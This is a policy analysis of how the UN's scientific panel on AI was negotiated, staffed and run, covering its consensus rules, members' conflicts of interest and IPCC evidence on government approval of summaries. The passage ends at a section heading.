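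Governments kept changing the wording on nominations until the end. Rev2 and rev3 called for "due consideration" of nominations from member states and of "other nominations". Rev4 dropped the phrase, and the final resolution restored it for member states only. The Secretary-General can still choose a scientist nominated by a university, for example, but has no explicit duty to consider that nomination.

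### What each side wanted

Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. In June 2026, he gave an insider's account of the negotiations in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He wrote that the bloc wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and a bigger role in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel governments might use to influence the panel.

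This is one side's account, but other evidence supports it. Rev1 included a plenary, which was such a link, but the final text did not. France's representative later told the General Assembly that France had worked to protect the panel's independence while states were drafting its mandate.

Both positions were reasonable, and both suited the countries that held them. Governments with few AI specialists can't easily check what experts tell them, so they have a greater need for a formal way to ask questions and complain. Rich countries risked less by leaving the panel to the experts, because most AI research is done there and in China, and any panel that reviews the literature will draw heavily on that research.

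The two sides agreed more easily on which other groups to keep out. Oweke recalls broad support for protecting the panel from large technology companies. Governments also wanted to protect it from the UN's own agencies, which compete for money and for responsibility over AI. They wanted to limit the agencies to administrative and logistical help.

Member states could not agree on detailed rules for the panel, so they adopted what Oweke calls "a vague resolution out of political expediency". The resolution does not specify who should write the panel's rules, so in practice the job fell to the panel. In the IPCC and IPBES, by contrast, a plenary of governments sets the rules of procedure.

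Oweke thinks this was a lot to ask of 40 people who mostly meet online and know little about UN procedure. That is a fair worry, but leaving the rules to governments could have been worse. Governments insisted on writing the chemicals panel's rules themselves, and its first plenary ended without any. The AI panel first met 19 days after its members' terms began.

### The final terms

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to its record. This means that no country asked for a vote, though some may still have disliked the text.

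The UN General Assembly's four-page resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), creates a panel of 40 people who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They must produce one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, based on existing research, and may add briefs on particular themes. The report must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The members choose two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, and can add up to three vice-chairs.

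The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly meeting that the same resolution set up. Its co-chairs also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views". Governments can use these sessions to ask for a topic or criticise a finding, but the panel does not have to act on what they say.

The resolution gives states no opportunity to approve the report, but it does not expressly rule out approval. The UN's FAQ states that the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", though a web page is a weaker guarantee than a resolution. Even so, a government that wanted to change a report would have to persuade the panel or get the Assembly to change the rules.

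When the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027, it may decide whether the panel's terms should continue, more than a year before the members' terms of office end in February 2029. The panel also plans to publish its first full report in 2027. Governments that dislike the report can't edit it, but they could try to change the panel or close it down. The panel is slightly more secure because the final text only permits a review, whereas Rev2 would have required one.

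Military AI is outside the panel's scope, and the negotiators made this limit stricter between drafts. In rev3, only the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI, but from rev4 onwards the limit also covers the panel's activities. Global Partners Digital had warned in June that such a limit could exclude systems with both civilian and military uses. For example, if a model can find security flaws in hospital software, the panel can assess the danger of criminals using it, but it is unclear whether the panel could discuss an army using the same model for the same purpose.

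The UN panel mainly combines the governmental and independent models. Governments founded it, limited its scope and appointed its members, but the scientists decide what goes in the reports. UNSCEAR has a similar relationship with the General Assembly, except that its member states name their own experts. The Assembly would have had no role in an NGO-housed panel. The AI panel has few features of the multi-stakeholder model. Anyone could apply to join, and foundations and companies may donate money, but no group outside government has a reserved seat.

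The panel's co-chairs also have less power than the chair of the Safety Report. Bengio has the final say over that report, but at the UN he is one of two co-chairs, and the resolution gives neither of them special authority over what the panel writes.

### The vote on the members

On 4 February 2026, Guterres proposed 40 people chosen from more than 2,600 applicants. The General Assembly appointed them all without changing the list, although the negotiators had deleted the word "closed". IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives 12 February as the start of their terms.

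This time the United States asked for a vote. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026) reports that 117 countries voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but was concerned about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated. China, Russia and the United States' European allies voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

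The United States objected to the panel's existence, calling it an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". This objection is about what the UN may do, not who the 40 experts are (two are American) or how they write their reports, so the independence that richer countries had won in the negotiations did not address it. A defender of the panel could reply that reviewing research is a modest task, and that UNSCEAR has done it for the UN since the 1950s on a subject at least as sensitive. But a government that thinks individual countries should set their own AI policy may regard even a shared scientific report as a first step towards international rules.

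Support for the panel was also thinner than the margin suggests. Of the UN's 193 members, 117 voted in favor, or about three fifths, and 72 did not take part. Countries miss votes for many reasons, so their absence isn't evidence of opposition.

The vote shows an advantage of creating a panel through the General Assembly, where a majority can appoint members over a powerful country's objection. If the appointments had required consensus in a plenary, the United States could have held up the panel before it met.

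### The panel's working rules

At its first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the panel elected as co-chairs Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Their briefing to the General Assembly on 19 June is the best public guide to the rules the panel has adopted since then. UN Transcripts has published an automatic transcript, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

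Bengio said the panel had divided itself into seven working groups. They cover the science of AI; its uses in fields such as health and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and the management of AI systems. Members ranked the groups they wanted to join. They agreed unanimously that every member can read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. A volunteer keeps each group on schedule but has no extra say over the text.

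The whole panel met online every week. After a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, it added a smaller editorial group to make urgent decisions about the text. This group had at least one volunteer from each working group, and any other member could attend. Most members therefore had two or three meetings a week, on top of their normal jobs.

The panel also decided in Madrid how to handle a member whose objection to a conclusion held up the whole report. When the writing period ended, each member would read the full text and either sign off or refuse, and the report would record any refusals at the end. "So no one can actually veto what the majority of the panel members think", Bengio told the Assembly. The Safety Report has a similar rule for its Expert Advisory Panel, but there the dissenters are government nominees and only the chair can overrule them.

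Ressa added that any member could challenge wording, contribute evidence or put on record that they could not support a sentence. Members must keep their disclosures of interests up to date, and the panel limits who can attend its meetings or see its documents.

These rules are sensible, but they don't specify how many members must agree before a sentence goes into a report. Bengio once spoke of including statements that "a sufficient majority" supported, which could mean anything from 21 of the 40 members to nearly all of them.

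At the same briefing, governments were already trying to influence the panel. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China's own representative hoped for practical ones. India wanted strict adherence to the mandate and equal attention to the benefits of AI. Russia expected a politically neutral text that kept to non-military uses.

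Bengio told Uruguay that the panel did not make recommendations, because doing so would "very quickly" politicise it. Governments disagreed with each other, so no answer could have satisfied them all, which made this one easier to give. India had just told the panel not to prescribe policy, and Switzerland made the same point later in the meeting.

### How the panel agreed the Preliminary Report

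The panel published its first report on 1 July, less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members. It called the report "preliminary" because there had been too little time for a comprehensive one. By the panel's own account, its members held more than 60 online meetings in addition to meeting in Madrid (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

No member used the right to refuse, so the report contains no recorded dissent. Its disclaimer describes the content as "a broad consensus" and says that no member is expected to endorse every point. The panel claims "full discretion" over what it included, and the report does not represent the views of the UN or any government.

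Governments seem to have had little chance to interfere with the wording. At the June briefing, less than two weeks before publication, South Korea's representative said the co-chairs had shared only the "skeletons" of the report and asked to see it before the Global Dialogue. Delegations received the report at the same time as everyone else, five days before the Dialogue began on 6 July.

Some of the text might not have survived line-by-line approval by governments. The executive summary warns that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". The panel includes members from China, Russia and Iran, whose governments might well have objected to the word "authoritarian". The summary also estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15 per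 cent. These figures are weaker evidence of the panel's independence, because most governments would be glad to see them published. Russia had complained about such concentration at the briefing.

Elsewhere the summary is more cautious, attributing AI-assisted cyberattacks to "criminals and bad actors", while the 2026 Safety Report's list of recent developments mentions groups associated with states. The UN panel's non-military mandate may explain the difference, but so may the tendency of large committees to choose cautious wording.

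The panel also came close to prescribing policy. According to the summary, people can enjoy some of AI's benefits safely only with "dedicated investments and policies to incentivize equitable access and reward innovation". A strict reader of the resolution would call that a recommendation, but it is mild and leaves governments free to choose the policies.

Ressa acknowledged in June that because the panel sought consensus, its 40 scientists would "build toward the center" and the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If 25 members thought AI agents would probably cause a serious accident within five years and 15 thought the evidence was too thin, all 40 could still sign a statement that such accidents are possible. Nobody would need to record a dissent, and readers would not learn that most of the panel was more worried than the text suggests.

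Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden made a related complaint a week after publication. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel has a mandate to document disagreement but instead presents "a smoothed broad consensus". They want it to publish its threshold for consensus, how it handles minority views and how it chooses its priorities. Virginia Dignum supports the idea of the panel, having served on the High-Level Advisory Body that proposed it.

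Tucker and colleagues also find it unclear whether governments filter what the panel writes. The evidence suggests they do not, since the UN says it does not review the findings and governments saw the text late. Their complaint about method is stronger. The co-chairs told the Assembly about a procedure for dissent, but the report's two-page account of how the panel works does not mention it.

They also point out that the report warns against relying on AI developers' assessments of their own systems, yet draws many of its claims about AI capabilities from developers or people close to them. The panel had little choice, since developers produce so much of the evidence, but it could have marked which findings depended on them. Outside reviewers might have asked for this. The panel says wider consultation with external experts will follow the Preliminary Report, but Bengio told the Assembly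 only that it might "potentially" set up a way to do this.

Most of these problems would be easy to fix before the full report in 2027. The panel could publish its sign-off procedure and, as a survey would, the range of members' views on the most disputed questions. It would not need permission from governments for either step, because the resolution left it free to write its own rules.

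## Who should choose the experts and check their interests

Governments cannot edit the UN AI panel's reports, so their best chance to influence the reports is when the 40 people who write them are chosen. Who should choose these people is disputed.

If governments nominate the experts, countries with few famous scientists get seats, and a ministry will find it awkward to dismiss a report that its own nominee helped write. But a government may value loyalty above expertise. Ukraine raised a similar worry about Russia's nominee, citing the nominee's close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

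If UN officials or other scientists choose the experts, they can pick people whom a government might never nominate. For example, Maria Ressa, now the panel's co-chair, faced criminal charges in the Philippines under President Duterte. But selectors have to judge strangers quickly, and the easiest signs of quality to check are prizes, citation counts and recommendations from people they know, all of which favour scientists at rich universities.

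### How the UN chose 40 people from 2,600

The UN combined open applications with nominations by member states. Anyone could apply through its *Open Call for Candidates* between 25 September and 31 October 2025 by submitting a form and a CV of up to three pages, in English. Applications came from over 140 countries, and about one applicant in 65 got a seat.

After the vote, the United Nations announced that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told journalists that the UN chose the 40 for their globally recognised expertise and also considered geography and gender (UN News, 2026).

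This gave the UN's agencies more than the administrative role governments had wanted for them. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so a state that disliked one candidate could only oppose all 40 or abstain, as Ukraine did.

The United States complained about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the panel, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The United States opposed the panel's existence, so a more open procedure would probably not have won its vote, but the complaint has some substance. The UN's FAQ gives the selection criteria and the number of applicants, but not how the reviewers weighed the criteria, how many applicants came from each region or how many of the 40 members a government had nominated. The IPCC's Bureau, by contrast, has to explain its choice of authors to the plenary.

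Some selection took place before reviewers read any applications. The post is unpaid and involves frequent meetings, and a company researcher or a professor at a wealthy university can usually find the time more easily than a lecturer with a full teaching load. The English-only form may have deterred others.

### Who the members are

The United Nations' official list, *Panel Members*, gives each member's nationality and a short biography. Sorting the nationalities by UN regional group produces these totals.

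| Regional group | UN member states | Panel members | Of whom women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 | 5 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 | 3 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 1 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 | 7 |
| Total | 193 | 40 | 19 |

The "others" in the last group include the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye. If seats were proportional to the number of states in each group, that group would have six members instead of 15, and Africa would have 11. By population, Asia-Pacific is the most underrepresented, with a quarter of the seats and more than half of the world's people. About half of the panel comes from developing countries, counting Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as developing.

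The panel is less geographically spread than its members' nationalities suggest. Four of the eight African members are professors in Luxembourg, Switzerland, the United States and Canada. The members from Iran, Latvia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis work at American universities. Only two of the 40 members are American, but 11 have posts at US institutions, eight at universities and three at technology companies.

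Choosing experts who work outside their home countries has benefits as well as drawbacks. A Senegalese scientist at Princeton may understand both the latest research and what Senegal needs from it. But a colleague who works in Dakar is more likely to know what happens when a clinic tries to run an AI system on an unreliable power supply.

The limit of two members per employer does more to prevent clustering. Princeton and ETH Zurich have both reached it. But the limit does not cover professional networks, and ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, counts four of its people on the panel.

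By main employer, 31 members work at universities or in publicly funded research, seven at companies, one at a health charity and one at a news organisation. Oweke wrote that four of the 40 had their main jobs at large US technology firms, and the list bears this out:

- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft
- Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind
- Maximilian Nickel at Meta
- Silvio Savarese at Salesforce

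The other three are Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank and the expert Ukraine objected to; Román Orús of Multiverse Computing; and Awa Bousso Dramé, who runs CoastGIS.

A count of main employers misses other commercial ties. For example, Jian Wang, who directs a Chinese research laboratory, founded Alibaba Cloud, and Tuka Alhanai, who leads research at NYU Abu Dhabi, is also a founding partner of an AI services firm. Morse and her co-authors proposed a ban on current industry and government staff. It would have excluded at least the seven company employees, and it might also have excluded members who work for government research agencies.

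The panel's members are less varied by field than by region. About 30 members are computer scientists or AI engineers. The rest include two physicists, a physician, a philosopher, a journalist and an expert on children's rights online. Only one member, Leslie Teo of Singapore, lists experience as an economist, although the panel has a working group on the economy.

### What counts of IPCC authors can show

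Esteve Corbera and colleagues (2016), in *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, traced where the people who wrote the IPCC's 2014 report on cutting emissions had trained and worked, and which of them had written papers together. British and American institutions dominated the authors' training, and a small number of authors regularly wrote together. Economists, engineers and natural scientists were central, and the humanities had almost no part. Corbera and his colleagues therefore doubted that recruiting from more countries would add as many new points of view as people had assumed.

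The IPCC has since become more balanced. Of the 721 experts it chose in 2018 for its sixth assessment, 44 per cent came from developing countries or economies in transition, up from 37 per cent in the previous round. The share of women rose from 21 to 33 per cent. The UN AI panel does better on both measures, but the finding about training also applies to it. Its members from Mexico, South Korea and Cabo Verde, for example, earned their doctorates in the United States or Britain.

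Counts like these show who is missing and how closely the others are connected, but they are weak evidence of quality. Scientists from only three universities could accurately report how often a model fails a safety test, because the answer does not depend on where they studied. Their backgrounds matter more when they decide which harms deserve a chapter or how much evidence they need before calling a risk serious.

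The UN panel and the Safety Report are connected, so governments should not treat agreement between them as two independent confirmations. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and chairs the Safety Report. Mila, the institute he founded, reports that several other members of its community contributed to the UN panel's first report, which also cites an update to the Safety Report.

### How panels control conflicts of interest

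An expert has a conflict of interest if they, or someone close to them, could gain or lose from what the panel concludes. For example, a professor who owns shares in an AI developer has a conflict when the panel assesses whether that developer's models are safe. As on the ozone panel, a strong opinion alone does not count as a conflict.

The mildest control is to have experts disclose their interests. Tucker and colleagues, the Umeå researchers who criticised the panel's first report, compare three ways of doing this. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. IPCC authors make confidential declarations, which a standing committee reviews.

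The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its first two decades. In 2010, after critics found errors in its 2007 report, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review its procedures. The council recommended a rigorous policy, and the IPCC's member governments adopted one in 2011. It requires the IPCC's elected leaders, authors, review editors and technical staff to declare their interests before they start and update the declarations if anything changes. Anyone with a conflict they cannot resolve should not serve. The IPCC can make an exception for an author whose contribution is unique, if it can manage the conflict and discloses it publicly.

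That exception would be useful for AI, because a handful of companies employ many of the people who understand the largest models. A panel could include such a person but require recusal, so that they take no part in discussing or drafting text on subjects where they have a conflict of interest. Excluding them entirely is safer, but the panel then loses their knowledge of other subjects.

The UN General Assembly resolution that founded the UN panel requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests. But it does not require anyone to publish the declarations, and it does not specify who reviews them or what happens to a member with a conflict. It is stricter with donors, whose contributions must be made public.

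Because the panel writes its own rules, members with conflicts may help to draft the ones that will apply to them.

Members have also promised, as UN "experts on mission", not to take instructions from any government or other source. This covers orders from a minister or manager but does little about incentives, because an employee who owns company shares knows without being told which findings would lower the value of those shares.

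The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows why recusal matters. Neznamov works for Sberbank, and the report cites a magazine article about the diagnostic accuracy of a health assistant built on the bank's GigaChat model, as well as a post from one of the bank's subsidiaries about a new version of GigaChat. Nickel works for Meta, and the report cites a paper on Meta's Llama models. The report covers models from many companies and countries, so these citations are not evidence of favouritism. But its account of how the panel works does not mention recusal, and readers cannot tell whether either man worked on the passages about his employer's products.

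People may disclose more in a confidential declaration, such as a spouse's investments, if only a committee will see it. But outsiders then have to trust the committee, and the UN panel is too new to have earned that trust. A reasonable compromise would be to publish each member's employers, research funders, company shares and recusals, and let a committee keep the exact sums and family details private.

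### The critique of July 2026

Tucker and colleagues want the panel to go further and publish comprehensive declarations of interests for every member. They object that the panel asks the public to trust it without showing why it should. The panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not disclose the amounts or conditions. They stress that they do not doubt the members' integrity and have no evidence of "capture", meaning control by the interests the panel is supposed to assess.

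They make five recommendations. They think the panel could carry out the first three itself, but that the last two are up to member states and the UN Secretariat.

| Recommendation | What the panel or the UN has already done |
|---|---|
| Publish how the panel assesses evidence, sets priorities and decides when members disagree | The co-chairs described a sign-off procedure to the General Assembly, but the report omits it |
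| Publish meeting summaries, evidence submissions and replies to experts' comments | The report gives the number of meetings |
| Present competing scientific views and the strength of the evidence for each | Members may refuse to sign off, but none did |
| Publish members' interests and donors' terms, and create a conflicts committee with recusal rules | Members have to disclose their interests, and the report names the donors |
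| Pool the panel's funding and separate its scientific work from its secretariat | Drafting staff answer to the panel on content |

The fourth recommendation is the most urgent, and the panel can carry out most of it without waiting for governments. Its members could publish their declarations of interests now and agree when to recuse themselves. They would need help with the committee, since 40 colleagues are badly placed to judge each other. The AI Policy Lab (2025), where the critics work, had earlier suggested a scientific advisory board to provide oversight and peer review. A few such outsiders, with no stake in AI companies, could also review the declarations.

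The critics are less convincing about the report's priorities. They argue that it concentrates on advanced AI and catastrophic risk, as some of the panel's most prominent members do in their own research, and covers the harms of existing systems much less thoroughly. But the summary's section on risks begins with AI-generated images of child abuse, deepfakes and chatbots linked to deaths before turning to catastrophe, and the report has separate chapters on the economy, human rights and child safety. Tucker and colleagues are right, however, that the panel does not explain how it ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether the evidence or the membership determined the order.

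Friendly governments had asked for some of the same things. At the vote to appoint the panel's members, Britain's representative urged them to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

The panel does not appear to have answered the five recommendations publicly. The UN's general position, set out before the critique, is that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help keep the panel impartial. The pressure grew that September, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". These ties do not show that anyone changed a finding, but readers could have judged for themselves how much they mattered if the panel had published its members' interests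 and its rules for managing them.

### Would different experts have reached different findings?

Neither the panel's critics nor its defenders have shown that the selection method changed a finding. A list of members' employers is not enough to tell whether it did, because a Meta researcher and a university professor may interpret the same evidence in the same way. It would be more useful to compare the panel's members with the people who could have served instead.

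The UN is well placed to make that comparison because it has 2,600 applications. It could ask the members and the best-qualified unsuccessful applicants to answer the same questions anonymously, such as how likely AI agents are to cause a serious accident within five years. If the two groups gave similar answers, critics would have less reason to think the selection had biased the panel. If the members were consistently more or less worried than the unsuccessful applicants, the UN would know which kind of bias to look for in the selection.

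Small differences between the panel's views and the applicants' would not show that the selection was biased. Suppose half of the qualified applicants think such an accident is likely. If a panel of 40 were drawn from them at random, an average of 20 members would agree, and the number would fall between 14 and 26 about 19 times in 20. Only a result outside that range, such as 30 of the 40, would be good evidence that the selection had favoured one view.

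Even a clear difference in opinion might not affect the report, since members have to persuade each other and cite evidence. The UN could test this by giving two small teams the same studies and asking each to write the same section, with company employees on only one team. Reviewers who did not know which team wrote which draft could compare the two for errors, omissions and unjustified confidence. Any two teams will differ somewhat, so the UN would have to repeat the trial with several teams and topics.

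The panel's forecasts will eventually provide evidence too. If the panel underestimates how fast AI improves, the cause could be its members' interests or a mistake that nearly every expert made. Comparing its forecasts with those of unsuccessful applicants would help to show which, but only if the UN collects the applicants' forecasts before the outcome is known.

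## Does government approval weaken a report or give it authority?

If governments must approve the summary, they can influence it after the experts have drafted it. Critics predict that this will weaken the report because any state can withhold its approval, so unwelcome findings will be removed and the others will become vague. Supporters predict that officials' questions will make the text clearer, and that governments will find it hard to disown sentences they have agreed to.

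Government approval might remove a summary's most awkward findings and also give the remaining ones more authority. Nearly all the detailed evidence on this comes from the IPCC.

Even Chris Field, who defends government approval, has conceded that scientists can move findings into or out of a summary, whereas governments can only take them out. He told reporters that governments have a "one-way valve", according to the Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014). This slightly overstates the limit, because governments can ask the authors to add something from the full report. In 2014, small island states and others asked for a category of scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C, and the authors included it, according to *Knowledge Politics in the Context of International Climate Negotiations* (2023), a paper from SWP, a German foreign policy institute.

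### How summaries change before approval

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the draft that governments received for comment with the final version for all eight summaries from the IPCC's assessments of 2007 and 2013–14. Every summary grew, by 17 to 53 per cent. In six of them, authors and governments cut only 7 to 17 words for every 100 they added. They cut more from the 2007 summary on impacts (47 words for every 100 added) and the 2014 summary on cutting emissions (33 words), both of which came out of unusually tense sessions.

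Politically sensitive passages often grew too. The text on an apparent pause in warming went from 54 words to 128, and the text on global economic impacts from 113 to 259. The passage on the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide the world can emit while staying below a given temperature, nearly doubled in length despite objections. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions in 2013, and delegates approved that part of the summary last, according to *Changing climate change*, a study of the idea's history.

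Length is a poor measure of strength, however, because caveats also add words. Mach and colleagues therefore classified all 886 changes to the 2014 summary on the impacts of climate change by purpose. The authors made 598 of the changes before the approval session, after reading governments' written comments, and the other 288 came during the session.

| Purpose of the change | Share before the session | Share during the session |
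|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| More complete examples | 8% | 15% |
| Relevance to policy | 6% | 15% |

These figures support the view that delegates mostly ask for useful changes. But Field, who co-wrote the study, had co-chaired the group that wrote this summary, and the researchers classified the changes themselves. A critic might say that some changes the researchers attributed to "emphasis" or "balance" weakened the text. The researchers published the full list of changes, so critics can reclassify them.

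The timing of the changes matters more for the design of an AI panel. Two thirds of them came from written comments, which governments can send even when they have no power to approve the text. A panel without government approval may therefore still get much of the improvement that supporters credit to approval. But authors may take a written comment more seriously when they know the government that sent it can later block the sentence.

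### The Berlin session of 2014

The strongest evidence of dilution comes from the session on cutting emissions. Delegates from 107 countries attended it in Berlin, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). RenewEconomy reported that they deleted every graph and passage about the emissions of particular regions or groups of countries and kept only global totals.

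Readers lost, for example, the draft's finding that upper-middle-income countries, a group that includes China, had accounted for 75 per cent of the rise in global emissions between 2000 and 2010, according to GPS Daily. Readers might have concluded that these countries should accept limits on their emissions. The magazine Third World Resurgence reports that India, China, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Botswana and others objected that grouping countries by income was methodologically flawed and inconsistent with the IPCC's usual practice.

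The objection to grouping countries by current income was reasonable, because a country that was poor in 2000 and much richer by 2010 would count as richer for the whole decade. But the authors could have addressed this by showing the same data under several groupings. Delegates also removed the regional figures, which did not depend on income groupings.

The section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233, by Mach and colleagues' count. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped write it, described what happened in a letter to the session's co-chairs, which he published in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). The section reached the plenary at about 10 p.m. on the last Friday. When delegates would not discuss it there, the co-chairs gave a smaller group two hours to find acceptable wording. Several members of that group, perhaps most, were also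 negotiators in the UN climate talks, so they were judging text about their own agreements. Stavins thought this gave them an "irreconcilable conflict of interest".

The passage on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions targets for developed countries, shows what the group did.

| | Authors' draft, 7 April | Approved text, 12 April |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the treaty | "the first binding step", but with "limited effects on global emissions" | It "offers lessons" for meeting the aim of the UN climate convention |
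| Explanation | Some countries did not ratify it, some missed their targets, and the targets covered only part of the world economy | The lessons concern participation, implementation, flexibility mechanisms and environmental effectiveness |
| Carbon credits from developing countries | Credits for more than 1.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with mixed environmental results | No details |
| Strength of evidence | Medium evidence, low agreement | Medium evidence, low agreement |

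Nothing in the approved version is false, but an official can't learn from it what the treaty's lessons are. The label in the last row also makes little sense now, because scholars could well disagree about whether the treaty had cut emissions, but hardly about whether it "offers lessons".

In their reply, *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014), the IPCC co-chairs acknowledged that they had lost text because governments were unlikely to approve all of it. They correctly pointed out that the authors had also agreed to the final wording, but the plenary approved the section at about 3 a.m., when the likely alternative was to have no section.

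Authors do have some bargaining power. *Governmental Approval* recounts a dispute over a paragraph on climate justice in the IPCC's 2014 synthesis report. The philosopher John Broome recalled that delegates nearly deleted it, then became "suddenly more cooperative" when the authors threatened to resign.

People who worked on the Berlin report drew different lessons from it. David Victor, one of its authors, told National Geographic (2014) that intergovernmental bodies working by consensus are "very bad at handling politically difficult topics", and he saw no way to fix this. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha wanted to keep government approval, but with earlier and more frequent discussions between authors and officials. SEI's *Political implications of data presentation*, a summary of their article, explains that they thought shielding the text from governments would make it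 less relevant to policy.

Mach and colleagues provide some support for that remedy. In 2014, two draft IPCC summaries each had a box on the climate convention's goal of preventing dangerous warming. After long discussions, delegates approved the box in the summary on impacts, and it grew from 445 words to 593, but they deleted the 156-word box in the synthesis summary. Both boxes covered the same subject, so the way a session goes must matter as well as the topic.

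### The full report keeps what the summary loses

In Berlin, governments changed none of the chapters. Stavins stressed that the technical summary, which is longer than the approved summary and controlled by the scientists, was also "completely untouched". Broome, writing in the philosophy magazine tpm (2014), called it "fuller and more reliable" than the approved summary but thought its name put readers off. Approval in Berlin therefore made findings harder to notice but left them in the public record.

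Approval can still affect the chapters indirectly. IPCC procedures allow authors to revise a chapter to match the approved summary, and authors know while writing that delegates will challenge them. Expecting a challenge can improve the science. The scientists who wrote the chapter on the carbon budget had heard rumours that some governments disliked the idea, so they checked their text sentence by sentence to prepare for the dispute.

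Government approval can also make authors timid. *Inside the IPCC*, a 2024 book by social scientists who interviewed authors and followed the approval sessions, reports that authors drafting a summary often censor themselves by dropping a sentence or figure that has attracted hostile comments. Mach and colleagues could not detect anything that authors left out before governments saw the first draft.

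### The approvals of 2021 to 2023

The most recent round of IPCC reports produced similar disputes, and the sessions got harder as they moved from physics to policy. The 2021 session on physical science finished on time, but the 2022 session on cutting emissions overran by more than 40 hours. Delegates settled many arguments there by adding text and footnotes, which made the summary a third longer. The final session, in 2023, overran by 49 hours, and by the time it ended, many delegates had gone home, especially those from developing countries.

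Only about 40 governments took an active part in the approvals, according to *Inside the IPCC*. Approval of a summary therefore means that no government present objected strongly enough to stop it, which is weaker than endorsement by every member state.

The 2022 summary on impacts shows that a government's objection can make a text more accurate but less clear. The authors wanted to describe the damage if warming temporarily exceeded 1.5°C. China argued that there was too little evidence and wanted the summary to put less emphasis on that threshold. After days of argument, the approved paragraph described model-based studies as "limited", and a footnote explained why the authors still had high confidence that some effects would be irreversible. The section's opening statement kept its warning of "additional severe risks" above 1.5°C.

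Another dispute ended worse, with the loss of a chart comparing actual investment in cutting emissions with the investment needed. The United States objected to the chart's division of countries into developed and developing, while China insisted on it. Neither government's main complaint was about the investment figures. The authors offered a version without the division, China vetoed it, and a co-chair then removed the chart.

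Governments rejected one statement about fossil fuels in the 2023 synthesis summary but approved another with serious consequences for oil producers. The summary omits the sentence, opposed by Saudi Arabia, that named fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. SWP adds that it gives no dates for phasing out coal, oil or gas. But it does state that existing fossil-fuel facilities would emit more than the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C.

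### Do governments stand by what they approve?

There is less evidence that government approval gives a report authority, and in the clearest test, approval did not secure lasting support. In 2018 the United States joined other governments in approving the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, but stated for the record that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement of all of the findings". At the UN climate conference that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a decision to "welcome" the report.

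Approval may still have made the report harder to dismiss, since those governments argued over how to receive it rather than disputing its science line by line. *Governmental Approval* notes that campaigners also use approved summaries as evidence in court cases about climate policy. A lawyer can tell a judge that the government being sued accepted the text, but couldn't do so with a report signed only by scientists.

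*Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making* (De Pryck, 2021) helps explain why governments can approve a summary and later distance themselves from parts of it. This ethnographic study examines how authors and delegates agreed on the IPCC's 2014 synthesis summary. They reached consensus on the document as a whole, through many compromises, rather than on each statement. A delegation might accept a sentence it disliked because it had won a caveat elsewhere. Such compromises make agreement possible, but they weaken the claim that every government endorses every statement.

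### Scientists are cautious without governments too

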